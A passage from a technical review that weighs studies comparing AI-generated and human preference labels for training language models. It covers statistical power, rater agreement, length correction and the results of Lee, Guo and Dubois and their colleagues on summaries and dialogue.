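where $\delta$ is the margin, 1.645 sets the 5% error rate, and 1.282 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would succeed four times out of five if the policies really were equal. The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice when the win rate is 50%. A margin of five points requires about 860 comparisons, and a margin of three points about 2,400.

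A developer who wants to save money on labels may only need to show that AI feedback is not much worse than human feedback, since it would not matter if AI feedback were better. Showing that the AI-trained policy's win rate is above 45% takes about 620 comparisons.

The margin also has to allow for ties. Guo's raters could declare a tie, and did so for 21% to 36% of pairs even when one policy was clearly better overall. Lee's raters had to choose a winner even if they saw no difference. If they chose at random between RLAIF and RLHF for a third of the pairs, a five-point margin overall would allow a 7.5-point difference on the remaining pairs.

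### How many independent comparisons the raters made

Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 rating instances, each consisting of one post or conversation with several responses. Three people rated every instance, which produced about 18,000 ratings of individual responses. These were spread across all of the paper's experiments, including those on labeller size, labelling prompts and mixed feedback.

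One published p-value lets us roughly estimate how many judgements each win rate is based on. The difference between the large labeller's 71% and the small labeller's 68% had p = 0.07. If the difference was exactly three points, that implies about 1,500 judgements for each policy, though because the percentages are rounded, the number could be as low as about 850. Since all the experiments shared 2,000 posts and conversations, Lee's team probably counted each rater's choice separately. Each win rate would then be based on about 500 posts.

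Three ratings of one text are worth less than three independent comparisons. If the RLAIF policy happens to garble a summary, all three raters will probably mark it down, and their three votes record the same accident. Hiring more raters for that post reduces the effect of individual tastes and slips, but it adds no information about how the policy handles other posts. With three raters for each of $m$ posts, the effective number of comparisons is

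$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3m}{1 + 2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' choices on the same post. If the raters' choices were unrelated, $\rho$ would be 0 and every vote would count in full. If they always agreed, $\rho$ would be 1 and three raters would be no better than one.

Kendall's W for Lee's raters implies an average correlation between raters of 0.40 to 0.55. If their choices between the two trained policies are equally correlated, 1,500 votes on 500 posts are equivalent to about 710 to 830 independent comparisons, giving a 90% interval of about three points either way.

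On those assumptions, the uncorrected 50% on summaries supports equality within five points, though not clearly within three. The 52% on helpful dialogue is borderline even for a five-point margin. The corrected 47% on summaries does not support equality within five points, because its interval runs from about 44% to 50%, even before allowing for errors in the length correction. The most likely difference between human and AI labels is therefore small, but the Google study cannot rule out a modest advantage for human labels on summaries.

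The harmlessness result depends much less on sample size. A gap between 88% and 76% would be statistically significant with fewer than 100 independent responses from each policy.

### Results from different rating sessions

Lee's team held several rating sessions, and policies with the same description appear in more than one experiment. The team does not say whether these were the same trained models or new ones.

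| Policy compared with SFT | Experiment | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Main | 73% | 61% |
| RLHF | Mixing human and AI labels | 74% | 67% |
| RLAIF | Main | 71% | 59% |
| RLAIF | Labelling prompts | 67% | 63% |

For RLHF, the uncorrected win rates differ by one point and the corrected ones by six. For RLAIF, the later uncorrected figure is four points lower and the later corrected figure is four points higher. If the models were the same, the differences must come from the raters, the posts or the fitted regressions. If Lee's team trained new models, chance differences between training runs could also have contributed. Sampling error could account for much of the variation in either case.

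Comparing figures from different sessions can therefore favour either kind of label. Comparing RLHF's 67% with RLAIF's 59% would give human labels an eight-point advantage, while comparing RLHF's 61% with RLAIF's 63% would give AI labels a two-point advantage. The main comparison is more reliable because raters saw both policies' summaries of the same posts and ranked them together. The variation is still a reason to repeat the whole experiment, with newly trained policies, before relying on differences of a few points.

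### The blind check on 70 posts

In the first version of the paper, Lee and colleagues wrote that the RLHF policy "tends to hallucinate more frequently", or invent details. For example, its summary of a post by a student who had slept through a class added that the student was lazy. In a later version, they wrote only that the RLHF policy "sometimes hallucinates when the RLAIF policy does not". They also changed their claim that RLAIF's writing tends to be less fluent, saying instead that it sometimes is.

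The blind check on 70 posts did not confirm these impressions, but it was too small to refute them. If one policy invented a detail in 10% of its summaries and the other in 20%, a test with 70 summaries from each would detect the difference about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 summaries from each. A difference of that size might matter a good deal to a developer, even if raters liked both policies' summaries equally well overall.

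### The same AI labeller under a different training method

Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind also compared human and AI feedback on Reddit summaries. They trained an RLHF policy and an RLAIF policy by Lee's procedure, with the same sizes of PaLM 2. They then added an offline DPO policy, which learned from the existing human labels, and an online one, which learned from PaLM 2 L's choices between the policy's latest summaries. Three raters scored the four policies' summaries and picked the best.

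Raters judged the online policy's summary best for 58% of posts, the offline policy's for 7%, RLHF's for 6% and RLAIF's for 3%, with ties on the other 26%. These shares are consistent with a sample of about 100 posts. If so, RLHF's summary was best for about six posts and RLAIF's for about three. Chance would often produce a gap that size between two equally good policies, so the test provides almost no evidence about which of the two was better.

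The comparison by Guo's team provides much stronger evidence about how to use AI feedback. The online DPO policy came first 58% of the time and the RLAIF policy 3%, although both learned from the same labeller. Like Lee's team, Guo's team suspected that the reward model goes out of date during training. They tested this by training another online DPO policy with RLAIF's reward model in place of PaLM 2 L. It beat the RLAIF policy but won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the policy that learned directly from PaLM 2 L, according to Gemini Pro, the AI judge.

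The online policy wrote longer summaries, so Guo and colleagues sorted each policy's summaries into six groups by length and plotted the average human score for each group. At similar lengths, the online policy still scored highest. Unlike a regression, this method doesn't require a formula for how length affects scores, but it works only where the policies' lengths overlap.

In direct comparisons on all three of Lee's tasks, raters strongly preferred the online policy to the offline one.

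| Task | Online AI feedback wins | Tie | Offline human feedback wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The exact percentages are consistent with 91 comparisons for summaries and 78 for harmlessness. For summaries, that would mean 58 wins and 7 losses. These samples are big enough to detect such a large difference, though they would be nearly useless for proving equality.

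However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the online policy had both AI labels and fresh responses to learn from. People choosing between the same fresh responses might have done as well or better. Guo's team found that visible changes in a policy's behaviour took about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 labelled pairs at their batch size. At Lee's estimated prices, labelling that many pairs would cost about $170,000 with people and $15,000 with AI. This cost difference is a stronger practical argument for AI feedback than a tie on old labels, because few developers could afford to train online with human labellers.

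Online feedback also needed a good labeller. When PaLM 2 XS supplied the feedback, the policy's human score for summaries was 3.41, compared with 3.95 when PaLM 2 L supplied it. The RLHF policy scored 3.38 and the offline DPO policy 3.46, so the online policy with the small labeller was roughly level with the two trained on human labels. In Lee's experiments, replacing the large labeller with the small one had lowered the win rate by only about three points. The small model's errors may do more damage when the policy learns from each label directly than when a reward model first averages over thousands of them.

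Gemini Pro's comparisons also show why the human ratings were needed. Gemini Pro compared three online policies, each trained with a labeller of a different size, with both RLHF and RLAIF. All three beat RLHF more often than they beat RLAIF. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these win rates imply that RLAIF would beat RLHF about 60% of the time. But Lee's human raters, who judged policies trained by the same procedure, split evenly between RLAIF and RLHF.

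### A case where human labels did better

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system for developing training methods cheaply, using AI labels in place of human ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, on 10,000 examples of instructions and responses. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and both people and AI labellers chose between them. The human labels therefore compared the model's own responses, an advantage they lacked in the Google study.

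GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time, so by the usual check GPT-4 was about as good a labeller as a person. The researchers then trained policies with PPO and had people compare their outputs with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model won 44% of comparisons, the policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the policy trained on human labels won 55%, so GPT-4's labels produced just over half the improvement that human labels did.

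This is the clearest human-rated evidence that AI feedback doesn't match human feedback on general instructions, but the difference is not decisive. If people judged each of the 805 evaluation instructions once, a five-point gap would be about twice its standard error, which is the usual threshold for significance. Dubois and colleagues also treat the training and evaluation preferences as coming from a single human source. To the extent that the same people supplied both, the policy trained on human labels was trained to match its judges' preferences.

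Dubois and colleagues' main result is more favourable to AI labels, but it concerns the ranking of training methods rather than the quality of the resulting policies. They ranked eleven methods by training and evaluating them entirely with AI feedback, then ranked them again using people for both stages. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, so a researcher could use AI labels to decide which training method to develop. But the correlation would be just as high if every AI-trained policy were five points worse than its human-trained counterpart.

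Dubois and colleagues deliberately made the AI labels in that simulation imperfect by combining 13 simulated annotators, which used different models and prompts, and reversing a quarter of their choices at random. Without this variability, the simulation could not reproduce an effect seen with human labels, where policies got worse as training pushed the reward model's scores too high. A single GPT-4 prompt could match the annotators' average agreement and still produce labels that had different effects in training.

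| Study and task | AI labeller | Raters and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | PaLM 2 L | Three per text, part of about 2,000 instances | AI-trained policy wins 50%, or 47% corrected |
| Lee and colleagues, helpful dialogue | PaLM 2 L | Three per text, part of the same total | AI-trained policy wins 52%, or 50% corrected |
| Lee and colleagues, harmless dialogue | PaLM 2 L | Three per text, part of the same total | Harmless rate of 88% for AI, 76% for human labels |
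| Guo and colleagues, summaries, four policies | PaLM 2 L | Three per text, shares fit about 100 posts | RLHF best for 6%, RLAIF for 3%, online DPO for 58% |
| Guo and colleagues, summaries, DPO only | PaLM 2 L | Three per text, shares fit 91 posts | Online AI feedback wins 64%, loses 8% |
| Dubois and colleagues, instructions | GPT-4 | Human annotators, evaluation set of 805 instructions | 50% with AI labels, 55% with human labels, against Davinci003 |

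Anthropic's crowdworkers made thousands of comparisons, but their instructions had changed since training. The August 2026 test of probe-generated labels used newer models but apparently only about 42 pairs per comparison.

These results agree more than they appear to in the table. Under Lee's procedure, which used fixed response pairs and a reward model, human and AI labels produced summarisers that people could hardly tell apart. The large differences appeared when the AI labeller judged the policy's latest responses. The result from Dubois's team is the exception, and the broad range of instructions, the fresher human labels or a shared pool of annotators could each explain it.

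### The limits of human raters

Human ratings are the best available check on an AI judge, but individual raters are often wrong. Dubois's annotators agreed 66% of the time, as they would if each independently picked the better response 78% of the time. If one policy wrote the better response for 60% of prompts, such raters would give it a win rate of only 56%, because their mistakes would take away more wins than they added. Taking the majority vote of three raters would raise this to about 58%. Because rating errors pull win rates towards 50%, noisy ratings are weak evidence that two policies are equally good.

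Majority votes do not remove mistakes that raters share. If most people take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, a third rater will usually repeat the error of the first two. Guo's length experiment shows how much a single feature can change human scores. Raters might also miss a wrong date in an otherwise good answer, and they have no reason to look for one if they are asked only for an overall ranking. Asking about accuracy separately, as in the check on 70 posts, is a better way to find such errors if the sample is large enough and raters have time to compare each claim with the source.

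Better models are harder for raters to compare because, as Guo and colleagues point out, high-quality responses are harder to tell apart. They also note that they tested their method mainly on the smallest PaLM 2 model. If agreement between raters fell from 66% to 58%, a policy that is truly better on 60% of prompts would win only 54% of comparisons. Detecting that advantage with 80% power would take about 1,200 independent comparisons, twice as many as at 66% agreement.
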